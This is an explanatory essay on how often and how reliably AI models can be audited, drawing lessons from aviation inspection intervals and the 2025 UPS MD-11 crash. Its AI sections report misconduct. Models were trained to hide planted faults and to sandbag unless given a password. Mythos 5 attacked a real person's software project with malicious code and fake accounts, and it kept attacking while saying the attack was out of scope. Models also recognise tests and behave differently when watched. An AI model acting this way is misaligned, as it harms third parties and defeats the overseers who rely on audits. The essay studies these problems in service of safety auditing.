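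A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used as their auditor an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. They made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit and succeeded if any was right.

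| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of an answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model writes many varied prompts for each technique. Without it, the three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well. Honesty steering did harm because steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on those.

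Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the fault. The easiest models to audit were trained on documents describing the behaviour and received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. The average success rate on these was 51.3% across tools. The hardest were trained on example conversations and received the stronger kind. The average on these was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

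The misses clustered across repeated runs. With ordinary chat, the agent found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but in one version of a model biased against AI regulation, it found the bias in only 1 of 16. Changing the tool helped far more than repeating the audit would have. With an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, the agent found the bias in 14 of 16 runs. At the chat rate, an auditor would need about 32 runs to have the same chance of finding the bias as in a single run with the oracle.

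Every AuditBench model has a planted fault, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms on sound models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included both sound models and models that sandbagged, or hid an ability during a test. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The other three had harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, meant to confuse the auditors.

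The auditors first spent 160 person-hours on the five models without being allowed to train them. They caught one of the two sandbaggers, but missed the other and wrongly flagged all three sound models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved sound models too, so it worked less well as a test for sandbagging than as a repair.

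Auditors did much better when the model wasn't trained to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an automated agent at Anthropic found all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two sound ones. Three out of three is encouraging but weak evidence. By the same calculation as for the 29 cracks, we can be 95% confident only that the probability of detection is above 37%.

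The auditor's set-up also affects the result. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) compares automated auditors given the same instructions but different supporting material, such as a real codebase or earlier transcripts, and finds that the material can change what they elicit. A detection rate therefore applies only to a particular combination of auditor, tools and fault, much as a detection curve in aviation applies to one inspection method used on one kind of structure.

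### How far planted faults resemble natural ones

Planted faults could be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a fault that arises in ordinary training may be more diffuse. But Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models produced no reasoning about it for an auditor to read. A model that underperformed strategically, without being trained to, might write out its plan.

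Planting a fault can also damage the model in ways that affect how well the tools work. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as one about whether to buy a car. The models' chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's, and they scored 47% on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. In a second set of 19 models, a tool called the logit lens, which reads a model's intermediate predictions from its middle layers, worked better the more general knowledge the model had kept (a correlation of 0.76), so damage had apparently hidden the fault from that tool. Some models trained on synthetic documents had the opposite problem, with traces of the planted subject in their activity even on unrelated text.

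So a detection rate from planted faults may be too high or too low, and the direction of the error can differ from tool to tool. Aviation researchers addressed this problem by inspecting a retired 727 before taking it apart. A provider could do something similar by keeping model versions that turned out to be faulty, such as the flattering version of GPT-4o, and giving them to auditors who don't know their history. There would be only a few such versions, and everyone in the field would soon know the famous faults.

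### Models that recognise a test

A crack stays the same when a mechanic inspects it, but a language model can recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The theory of mechanical inspection does not cover this behaviour.

UK AISI encountered this problem while investigating a naturally occurring fault. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that during a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to get it accepted. The technical report on the same investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes 100 simulated exercises in which a model could try a similar attack on an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, and the later Opus 5.5 never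 did.

Järviniemi and colleagues can't say with confidence whether this apparent large improvement arose because the newer Claude models are safer or because they are better at spotting the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer models raised it much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

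Recognizing a test can bias the result in either direction. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, while one that thinks its surroundings are simulated may behave worse because it expects no one to get hurt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the attack in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated, so neither figure is easy to interpret.

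The problem extends beyond one incident. UK AISI had called test awareness an important limitation of its earlier work on Claude Mythos Preview. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports Anthropic's finding that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. The share was higher in the scenarios that matter most for safety, such as resisting shutdown.

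Suppose a model recognises 90% of an auditor's tests and behaves well in all of those, whatever it does elsewhere (an assumed worst case). Then 3,000 clean tests count as only 300, and the upper bound on the failure probability is 1% instead of 0.1%. If the model recognises every test, the clean record gives no bound. Running the same tests more often doesn't help, because the model can recognise them by the same features each time. Each generation of models may also be better at recognising tests, so a detection rate measured on last year's model could overstate how often the tests detect failures in this year's.

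A model's actions in a task can also differ from its answers to questions, even when it hasn't spotted a test. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident in simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real, unrelated person. When they asked Mythos 5 directly, it increasingly said that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked in every run they observed when they let it continue the task. An audit that consisted of questions would have missed the fault, however often it was repeated.

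### Whether looking inside avoids the problem

One reply is that an auditor who examines a model's internals needn't rely on its behaviour. Taylor and colleagues' game gives some support for this. Probes, simple classifiers trained to recognise deception in a model's internal activity, correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tasks, whereas reading transcripts and trying different prompts had been unreliable.

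The same probes raised false alarms on models that were sound but had odd habits, and the auditors had trouble calibrating them and knowing when to trust them. In AuditBench, five internal tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than with ordinary chat.

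A more basic limit is that a probe reads only the activity that a particular prompt produces. If the model recognises the prompt as a test, that activity may match a well-behaved model's. Another probe might detect the recognition itself, so the auditor would at least know to discount the result, but that probe would need its own measured detection rate.

Comparing weights avoids this difficulty because the weights are the same in a test as in real use. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* introduces a method that isolates the main direction in which further training changed a model's weights. This suits regular audits well because the auditor can compare the current version with the last one that passed. However, the auditor needs access to both sets of weights, and a fault already present in the older version won't appear in the difference.

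### When the inspected party chooses the moment

Failure-rate models assume that failures don't depend on when the inspector comes, but an arms-control inspector can't assume that about violations. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as one between an inspector and a party that has a legal obligation, may gain by breaking it, and plans any breach strategically. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) reports that the field began with arms control in the 1960s and has since spread to accounting, insurance and environmental checks.

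Dresher analysed an early game of this type in 1962. A small version has two days and one inspection. The other party can break the rule once, gaining 1 if it isn't caught and losing 1 if it is. It sees any inspection when it happens. If the inspector always comes on the same day, the other party breaks the rule on the other day and gains 1.

Suppose the inspector comes on the first day with probability x and otherwise on the second. Breaking the rule on the first day gains 1 − 2x on average. Waiting gains x on average, because the second day is safe only if the inspector has already come. The inspector does best by setting x = 1/3, which makes the two gains equal and cuts the other party's gain from 1 to 1/3. Tossing a coin would be worse, because the other party could wait and gain 1/2.

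With n days and one inspection, the same reasoning gives a gain of (n − 1)/(n + 1). For one inspection in 12 months, n is 12 and the gain is 11/13, so random timing doesn't make up for too few inspections. Avenhaus and Krieger's book *Inspection Games over Time* covers such timing problems.

Random timing matters most when the rule-breaker can remove the evidence. Suppose a breach lasts ten days and leaves no trace. If inspections happen every 30 days on known dates, the rule-breaker fits the breach between two visits, unseen. If visits happen at random moments, 30 days apart on average, an inspector who recognises the breach catches it 28% of the time.

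The inspector can still announce the procedure without announcing the dates. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, show that, under reasonable assumptions, announcing it in advance leads the other party to comply. As a simple illustration, suppose a one-day breach gains G if it succeeds and costs P if the inspector catches it. If the inspector comes on a random share q of days and finds a breach with probability p, breaking the rule doesn't pay when

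qp > G/(G + P)

If the penalty for being caught is nine times the gain from a violation, a perfect inspector has to visit on just over 10% of days to deter violations. An inspector with a 35.5% success rate, which AuditBench reports for ordinary chat, would have to visit on 28% of days.

This model fits a company that faces an outside auditor. The company could serve a more cautious version of its AI model during an announced audit, or switch off an expensive safeguard between audits, and it has something to lose if the auditor finds out. Surprise audits make sense in this case, provided the auditor tests the same AI model that ordinary users get.

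The case for random dates fits the AI model itself less well. A model with frozen weights that starts every conversation afresh has no record of when the last audit was, so random dates make no difference to it. But it can distinguish a test from ordinary use, so the auditor has to hide the audit among real requests, using tests that look real. UK AISI has made some progress on this. When its researchers ran real deployment tasks through their testing software, models couldn't reliably tell them from the original data, but scenarios designed to test safety remained somewhat recognisable as tests. An agent with a long-term memory is closer to the arms-control case, because it could store clues about when audits happen.

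A model would also need some aim that it pursues by misbehaving when no one is checking. The Mythos 5 evidence doesn't clearly show such an aim. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model's faulty reasoning was probably aimed at finishing its assigned task, and it misbehaved openly in the tests. A bug in the serving software or a change in users involves no opponent, so a provider that audits for those at random times spends more and gains nothing from the surprise.

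## How aviation sets, extends and corrects its intervals

A new airliner needs inspection intervals before its first delivery, when hardly any of its parts have a service record. Engineers choose the first intervals largely by judgement, and airlines lengthen or shorten them as experience builds up. Anyone scheduling audits for a new AI model starts from much the same position. Aviation has had decades to refine this process, but the process still failed in November 2025, when a cargo aircraft lost an engine in Louisville, Kentucky. The regulator had agreed to postpone the detailed inspection of the part that broke.

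### From a new design to a first interval

The standard method is MSG-3, named after the third Maintenance Steering Group, an industry task force. The previous version, MSG-2, focused on the failure rates of individual parts. MSG-3 starts from what each system has to do and also accounts for the cost of maintenance, according to the FAA's *Reliability Program Methods* (2018).

Working groups of engineers from the manufacturer and the airlines go through the aircraft system by system. For each way a function can fail, they ask whether the crew would notice during normal duties. Then they ask whether the failure threatens safety or, if it is hidden, whether it would do so in combination with one further failure. They use the answers to place each failure in one of five categories, numbered 5 to 9.

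| Category | Would the crew notice? | What the failure affects |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes | Safety |
| 6 | Yes | Operations, such as a delayed flight |
| 7 | Yes | Cost only |
| 8 | No | Safety, if one more failure follows |
| 9 | No | Operations or cost |

The group then considers possible tasks in a fixed order, from lubrication through inspection to replacement at a set age. For categories 6, 7 and 9, a task has to be worth its cost. For categories 5 and 8, the task has to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, or the manufacturer must redesign the item. The group sets the first interval from test results, experience with similar parts on older aircraft, and its members' judgement.

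An AI provider could answer the same questions before it had any failure data. A general outage would fall into category 6, and a misuse filter that has stopped working without anyone noticing into category 8. But the sorting is only useful if people correctly judge what each failure can cause.

The FAA's *Maintenance Review Boards, Maintenance Type Boards, and Original Equipment Manufacturer/Type Certificate Holder* (2024) sets out who approves an aircraft's minimum maintenance tasks and intervals. The manufacturer writes and owns the report that lists them, an industry steering committee accepts it, and the FAA approves it. The Maintenance Review Board consists only of FAA staff, although people often use its name for the whole process. The FAA must approve the report by the first delivery, because the manufacturer has to hand over complete maintenance instructions with the aircraft.

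The manufacturer must also show the FAA that mechanics can adequately perform the safety tasks in categories 5 and 8. Each airline then bases its own maintenance programme on the report and submits it to its national regulator.

### Limits an airline may not change

Some limits are stricter than those for ordinary maintenance tasks. Airworthiness limitations are mandatory inspection intervals and replacement ages, many of them for structure that could fail from fatigue. Certification maintenance requirements apply to systems and come from a safety assessment of when the gradual loss of a function becomes an unacceptable risk.

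The formula for hidden failures shows how such a requirement can arise. Suppose a backup valve fails silently once in a million flight hours on average, the main valve fails at the same rate, and the manufacturer must keep the combination below one in a billion hours (all assumed figures). With λ as the backup's failure rate, d as the main valve's and a as the permitted accident rate, the longest test interval is

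τ = 2a/(λd) = 2 × 10⁻⁹/(10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶) = 2,000 flight hours

An airline with 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would find a failed backup valve about once every three years. It could easily go two years without finding one, even if the valve failed twice as often as the manufacturer assumed. A clean record is therefore a poor reason to lengthen this inspection interval, and the airline has no authority to lengthen it.

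The FAA also bars airlines from changing other limits, including those in airworthiness directives (orders that usually follow the discovery of a fault) and those for certain fuel-tank tasks. An airline may not delete a category 5 or 8 task, even if the task has never revealed a problem.

Fatigue limits usually have two parts. The threshold is the age at which the first inspection is due, and the repeat interval is the time between inspections after that. With a threshold of 20,000 flight cycles and a repeat interval of 5,000 (assumed figures), mechanics inspect the part at 20,000, 25,000 and 30,000 cycles. The threshold can be long because a crack normally takes thousands of flights to start and grow, but the repeat interval must be shorter than the warning window. If cracks start early, a part can go through its whole warning window before its first detailed inspection.

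### Changing an interval from service data

A US airline can submit its intervals to the FAA for acceptance, or it can submit a reliability programme, which contains the standards it will use to set them. Once the FAA has accepted the programme, the airline may change many of its tasks and intervals without asking first, although the FAA can review the changes afterwards.

In return, the airline has to collect and analyse operating data, set performance standards, investigate departures from them and judge whether each task works. The evidence includes delays, pilots' log entries, unscheduled removals, the condition of disassembled parts and the findings of scheduled inspections. The airline can decide how many operational failures it will tolerate, but it may never accept a failure that directly affects safety.

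The FAA also defines task yield, the interval an airline used as a percentage of the longest one allowed. Yield matters because airlines often do a task early, when the aircraft is in the hangar anyway. Suppose an airline does a 600-hour check after 450 hours on average, a yield of 75%, and finds nothing in 60 checks. By the rule of three, the chance of a finding at about 450 hours is probably below 5%. That result is weak evidence of what a mechanic would find at 600 hours, and even weaker support for an extension to 750.

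Data can also justify a shorter interval, for example if mechanics keep finding parts close to failure. But if a fault is hidden and the inspection can't find it, the airline's records will look the same as if there were no fault.

### The loss of UPS flight 2976

On 4 November 2025, a UPS MD-11 cargo aircraft took off from Louisville for Honolulu. Just after the nose lifted, the left engine and the pylon attaching it to the wing tore away. The aircraft climbed to about 30 feet and crashed into buildings beyond the runway. All three pilots and 12 people on the ground died, one of them 51 days later.

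The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is still investigating the accident, so any account of the causes is provisional. Closing a hearing in May, the NTSB (2026) chair hoped to have answers by May 2027. On 30 November 2026, The Louisville Focal's *Judge Orders Boeing and Other Defendants to Release Withheld Documents* (2026) reported that the investigation was still open.

At the rear attachment of the pylon, two metal lugs held a steel spherical bearing between them. The bearing's outer ring, or race, had a groove around its inside. The race split in two, and the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* describes fatigue cracks that started around the entire edge of the groove. These cracks covered about 75% of the fracture surface, and the rest broke under excess load. A damaged race can change how the lugs share the load, and both lugs had developed fatigue cracks before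 they broke.

Boeing had been responsible for the MD-11 since buying its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997. Boeing had known since 2002 that these races could break. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) gives the fullest account of the earlier cases. AVweb's *Guest Post*, by a safety engineer who used to work at Boeing, gives the number of flight cycles at which five of them were found.

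| Found | Flight cycles | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| July 2002 | 8,515 | Race broken in half, one lug bent |
| August 2007 | 8,663 | Race fractured |
| September 2007 | 6,058 | Race fractured, one lug cracked |
| October 2008 | 11,172 | Race fractured |
| February 2009 | 13,650 | Race fractured |

In one of the cases reported to Boeing in the nine months after May 2008, a lug had also deformed, leaving a 0.027-inch gap between the two.

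### "Not a safety issue"

The cracked lug of September 2007 was Boeing's best chance to recognise the danger. The crack was too large for mechanics to smooth away, so Boeing recommended replacing the whole bulkhead, the part of the pylon that includes the lugs. Boeing also sent the case to its internal safety review board, which concluded that it was "not a safety issue".

Boeing told the FAA that its analysis had found that a crack in a lug would hardly grow, and that if one lug failed, the other would hold. Boeing also relied on two types of visual inspection, each due every 60 months on alternating schedules, so that a mechanic would look at the assembly every 30 months.

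FAA adviser Melanie Violette testified that the review process never received the information that a lug had cracked. Violette said the decision might well have been different with that information.

Boeing redesigned the bearing without the groove and, in May 2008, sent operators a service letter recommending the new part. Manufacturers normally use service letters for routine information and issue service bulletins for notable safety problems. Boeing described one incident in the letter, didn't mention lug cracking, and called the existing inspections sufficient. UPS decided it didn't need to do anything.

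Boeing updated the letter in 2011 to list four failures on three aircraft, but still said they posed no danger to flight. Boeing recommended replacing unserviceable bearings with the new design, but operators could still install the old one. UPS again made no change.

### Ten failures in scattered records

The NTSB found ten earlier failures. Operators had reported seven to Boeing and four to the FAA, but only two to both. The most recent, on a FedEx aircraft in December 2022, was reported to neither. In August 2007, FedEx told the FAA that a bearing race had fractured. Boeing approved the replacement of that bearing as a major repair, but investigators found no evidence that Boeing knew the old one had fractured.

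Even the reports that reached the FAA were hard to connect. AVweb's *NTSB*, an account of the hearing's first day, recounts testimony that people had entered parts under inconsistent names and codes, which makes it harder to search for trends. Boeing had formally reviewed only two of the failures, and it treated the second, on a UPS aircraft, as an extension of the 2007 case. Under current practice the two would be separate cases, which could prompt the FAA to investigate.

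Boeing no longer has its analysis of the 2002 failure. Scott Hirsch, Boeing's director of fleet operations, couldn't explain to the hearing why the company had sent some cases for review and not others.

### The inspections in between

According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, UPS's programme required both types of visual inspection of the attachment every 72 months, and mechanics had last completed them on 28 October 2021. If they always did both together, the longest gap between inspections was 2.4 times the 30 months Boeing had assumed when it judged the fault safe.

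On the accident aircraft, either the broken race was already visible in October 2021 and the mechanics missed it, or it became visible later and the warning window was at most about four years. A four-year window could pass without any inspection at a 72-month interval, but the 30-month interval that Boeing described would have guaranteed at least one.

It is less certain that a mechanic would have recognised the fault. The race is flush with the lugs until it breaks and its halves move outwards. The bearings are deep inside the structure, and mechanics inspected them with the pylon still on the wing. ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026) reports that the maintenance contractor said UPS had asked it to check for corrosion, not for signs of bearing failure. According to UPS, Boeing added a better inspection procedure to the maintenance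 manual but never added it to the approved schedule, which would have made it compulsory.

UPS has also argued that daily inspections would not have revealed the bearing failures (Z93 Country, 2026). The NTSB's chair stopped that line of questioning as speculative. UPS is probably right about a crack still hidden inside the race, but its argument is harder to believe for a race that has split and moved, because operators had identified the earlier failures by seeing the pieces stick out.

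Mechanics had completed a lubrication task that included the pylon's bearings on 18 October 2025, 17 days before the crash.

### A threshold raised past the aircraft's age

The lugs were also due for a special detailed inspection, which uses methods more sensitive than the eye. The original threshold was 19,900 cycles. In 2014, Boeing applied to raise the thresholds for 104 important structural parts of the MD-11, including the lugs. The lugs' new threshold would be 29,260 cycles. One purpose was to let airlines combine major maintenance tasks and keep aircraft out of service for less time.

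Boeing supported the application with a fatigue life calculated from certification data, and the FAA approved the application. The FAA relies heavily on the applicant's analysis when it reviews such requests. That analysis should include service experience, but part of that experience comes from the same safety reports that had left out most of the broken races. Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chair, told the hearing that "seemingly no one looked at these in-service failures".

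The accident aircraft had completed 21,043 cycles, 1,143 more than the old threshold and over 8,000 fewer than the new one. Its records contained no special detailed inspection of the lugs. At its lifetime average of roughly 620 cycles a year, it would have reached the old threshold around the beginning of 2024. An inspection then might have found cracks in the lugs, depending on when the cracks started.

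Even the old threshold looks too late for this fault. All five failures in the table were found before 14,000 cycles, so the first detailed inspection at 19,900 cycles could not have caught any of them. The five ages don't give a failure rate, because calculating one also requires the ages of the bearings that had not broken.

### What the grounding revealed

UPS stopped flying its MD-11s three days after the crash, and the FAA then barred the type from flying until operators had inspected and corrected their aircraft. It later extended the order to the similar DC-10. Inspectors found races that had moved out of place on three other UPS MD-11s and one DC-10.

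Three of UPS's 26 remaining MD-11s, or about 12%, had the hidden fault at the same time. If visual inspections every six years had found every broken race, the unavailability formula would give a failure rate of 2 × 0.115/6, or about 0.04 per aircraft per year. That is about one new failure a year at UPS alone, whereas the NTSB found ten in over 20 years across all operators. Three cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the rate may have risen as the aircraft aged. Still, the comparison suggests that mechanics missed some failures or that nobody reported them.

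The FAA cleared the MD-11 to fly again in early May 2026, provided that operators fitted new bearings and inspected them more often. FedEx resumed flights on 10 May, but UPS retired its MD-11s. Operators must now replace the bearings every 4,000 cycles, according to NTD's *NTSB Hearing on UPS Cargo Crash Reveals Systemic Gaps in Aircraft Safety*. That is about two thirds of the lowest age in the table. With scheduled replacement, safety no longer depends entirely on a mechanic spotting a broken race. Replacement at a fixed age suits this part because fatigue is a form of wear-out.

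### The formula, the classification and the data

The problem with Boeing's fatigue calculation was probably that it assumed the lug's bearing was intact; there is no public evidence of an arithmetical error. Under the Paris law, a formula for crack growth, the growth rate rises with the stress range to the power m. If a broken bearing race increased the stress range in a lug by half and m were 3 (both assumed), cracks would grow 3.4 times as fast, and a life of 29,260 cycles would shrink to about 8,700.

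Boeing's severity judgement explains why nobody made that second calculation. If a broken bearing cannot endanger the lugs, their threshold doesn't need to allow for one. The analysis during the aircraft's development had classified the lugs, but not the bearing, as principal structural elements, whose failure could be catastrophic.

The judgement also treated the second lug as a backup for the first, but the same broken bearing could damage both, a common-cause failure. Flying's *UPS Crash Hearing Scrutinizes MD-11 Design Component* notes that the "fail-safe" lugs failed at the same time.

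The mistake was harder to correct because the FAA received only four of the ten reports, though the undercount was probably the smaller part of the problem. A failure rate estimated from those four would be too low by a factor of 2.5. Under the square-root rule for the cheapest schedule, the interval would then be about 60% too long and the total cost about 11% above the minimum. The severity error was much larger because it left the loss of the aircraft out of the calculation.

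The reports' omissions mattered more than their number. UPS's director of quality assurance, Shannon Deckard, testified that the airline would have been more concerned if it had known about the damage to the lugs. But Boeing did know of a bent lug in 2002 and a cracked one in 2007, and it kept its conclusion. More reports would therefore not have been enough unless somebody also asked whether the new evidence contradicted the original judgement.

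On the evidence so far, the classification was the main failure, and gaps in the data helped it last for 18 years. The NTSB may still assign the causes differently. Boeing and UPS disagree about who should have required the better inspection. Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB and FAA investigator, told the Associated Press that Boeing, UPS, the FAA and the maintenance contractor had all contributed.

### What AI incident reporting would have to supply

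An AI provider could make the same mistake even with a correct formula. Suppose its staff class a model's strange habit as a quality problem because a filter should catch anything dangerous. They would then schedule audits as if a failure would do little harm. If the same fault also weakens the filter, the harm could be thousands of times greater, and a more precise failure rate would barely help.

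OpenAI made a smaller error of this kind when it trusted good test scores over its expert testers' doubts and released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

To prevent such errors, an incident record would need details that seem unimportant at the time. The MD-11 case suggests several.

| Problem in the MD-11 record | What an AI incident report could include |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent part names and codes | The exact model version, instructions, memory and serving software |
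| Damage to the lugs missing from the service letters | Any other safeguard that failed or came close to failing |
| Some reports reached only Boeing or only the FAA | A copy for the base model's developer, every company using a variant, and an outside body |
| Two failures filed as one case | A separate dated entry each time the fault recurs |

Other companies need copies of fault reports because many products share a base model. If one company finds a fault in its fine-tuned version of an open model, others using that model need to check their own versions, much as every MD-11 operator needed to know about a cracked lug. The provider of a closed model can notify its customers directly, but there may be no full list of the companies using an open one.

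Software teams often merge duplicate reports into one entry to keep the list of open problems short. Merging works for deciding what to repair, but it loses the count of incidents that an auditor needs to estimate a failure rate. The auditor also needs the total number of tasks the system has handled, because ten incidents in a thousand tasks call for a very different audit schedule from ten in a billion.

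Collecting reports is only useful if somebody can sort them. Boeing sends the FAA about 4,000 safety reports a year. About half describe potential safety issues, and 50 to 100 (at most 2.5% of the total) lead to airworthiness directives, so a reviewer can easily mistake an early warning for a report that doesn't require one. AI services have far more users than Boeing has operators, so their providers would probably need automated sorting, which can also misjudge severity.

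A provider could make its severity judgements easier to overturn by writing down what they depend on. Boeing, for example, could have written something like "safe as long as a broken race doesn't damage the lugs". Every later report of a bent or cracked lug would then have automatically reopened the case. For the AI model with the strange habit, any report that the filter had let a related answer through would do the same.

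### Whether a certified aircraft may keep learning

Aviation regulators have been cautious about parts that change their own behaviour. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA distinguished "learned" AI, whose training ends before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency limited its 2024 guidance to models trained in advance and frozen at approval. SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, also planned their joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, around models trained offline.

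None of these documents set out a full process for approving a model that changes its weights in flight. A manufacturer could collect data from aircraft in service, retrain the model on the ground and submit the new version as a design change. Under such rules, Cursor could still run its five-hour training loop, but each version would need approval before anyone used it.

FAA rules also require a complete maintenance programme by the first delivery, covering the aircraft's full planned life. The manufacturer can revise the programme later, but the first version has to be written for a known part, and a model that learned in flight could differ from the approved one after its first day in service.

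## Scheduling AI audits by calendar, by event or continuously

AI auditors can audit a model at fixed calendar intervals, audit it after a change or a warning sign, or monitor it continuously. A hospital has the same choices for its standby generator. A mechanic can start it on the first of every month or after every repair and fuel delivery, or a sensor can measure the battery voltage all day.

The best argument for scheduling audits by calendar is that they happen even if a provider changes a model without telling anyone. If audits are yearly, nobody relies on evidence more than a year old. A regulator can also check compliance by looking at the date of the last audit.

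Auditing a model after each update focuses testing on the times when new faults are most likely. The auditor doesn't repeat the same tests on a model that hasn't changed for nine months, and if a model changes twice in a week, the auditor can test the second version without waiting for next year's audit.

Continuous monitoring shortens the time between a fault and its discovery. It also uses real requests, so there is no test for the model to recognise. Vadlamani and colleagues favour it because inputs and users keep changing after release. They would treat an audit as a running estimate of the risk that a system is breaking a stated limit. But monitoring can only find failures that actually occur.

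### What restarts the clock under current rules

New York City has the simplest schedule. Under *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* in the Rules of the City of New York, an employer may not use an automated hiring tool if more than a year has passed since the tool's last bias audit. The auditor compares how often the tool selects applicants of different sexes and ethnic groups. The section lists no model changes that require an earlier audit, so a supplier could update the model the day after an audit without triggering another.

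The audit's results may be out of date on their first day. Auditors normally use records of the tool's past decisions, and the law sets no limit on how old these records may be, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The law also doesn't require employers to take any particular action on the results, although other laws still forbid discrimination.

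In December 2025, more than two years after New York City's AI hiring law took effect, the New York State Comptroller reported significant gaps in its enforcement, even though a yearly deadline should be easy to enforce (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The comptroller's auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and found mistakes in the city's compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

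The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) combines calendar-based, event-based and continuous checks. Providers of models that could pose risks across society can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to do a full risk assessment before release and to run lighter tests throughout the model's life. Each company chooses and has to justify the trigger points for these lighter tests, such as a date, an amount of training compute or a widening of user access. If the tests, monitoring after release or a serious incident gives cause for concern, the company must look more closely or repeat the full assessment.

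Signatories also review their own safety frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework no longer works. One such reason is a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, including one from another company. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission's enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

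Some AI developers have based the interval between assessments partly on how much training a model has had. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic committed to reassessing a model when it had four times the effective compute of the last model fully assessed, or after six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Effective compute accounts for better training methods as well as computing power. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised these documents, so the figures illustrate the approach rather than current policy.

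The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the type of change to decide whether a modified AI medical device needs a new application. When it authorises a device, it can also authorise a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, and what harm they could do. The manufacturer can then release those changes without a new application. A change outside the plan generally needs a new application, however recently the FDA reviewed the device.

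### How often live products change

Cursor can produce a new version of its coding model, Composer, every five hours. Its autocomplete model, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the company takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a Tab checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step. At that rate, running day and night, it could produce at least 4,380 versions between two yearly audits. They write that most other providers release a new model only every few months.

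Cursor would probably have to pause training if it held back releases for a long audit. Its training method needs users' reactions to the current version, because reactions to an older one describe a model that has since changed. Writing about Composer, Jackson and colleagues warn that training on older data would also raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

The high traffic helps a monitor because, at 400 million requests a day, even a version that lasts two hours handles about 33 million. Cursor learns almost at once whether users accept its suggestions, but they may accept code that contains a security flaw.

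### One audit repeated after a year

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested how long an audit result lasts. Facchini gave each model a startup pitch and a founder's profile and asked whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in their university and in names and pronouns that signalled gender and origin. The audit ran on 14 September 2025, exactly a year later, and again five weeks after that. The three rounds used 248,400 calls to models from five providers.

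By the second round, Google and Mistral had retired their original models, and DeepSeek's was no longer available through the same service. Only OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available under the same name, and its pattern of bias had changed. In 2025 it gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more than others on average. A year later the gap was €12,966, and the model no longer favored French names over white American ones.

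Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini measured had changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). No single change was significant after the stricter correction for testing nine at once, so the evidence is stronger that the overall pattern changed than that any particular bias did. The prompts were byte-for-byte identical, but the 2025 responses don't record which model produced them, and the only evidence that it was gpt-4.1 is the program that sent the requests.

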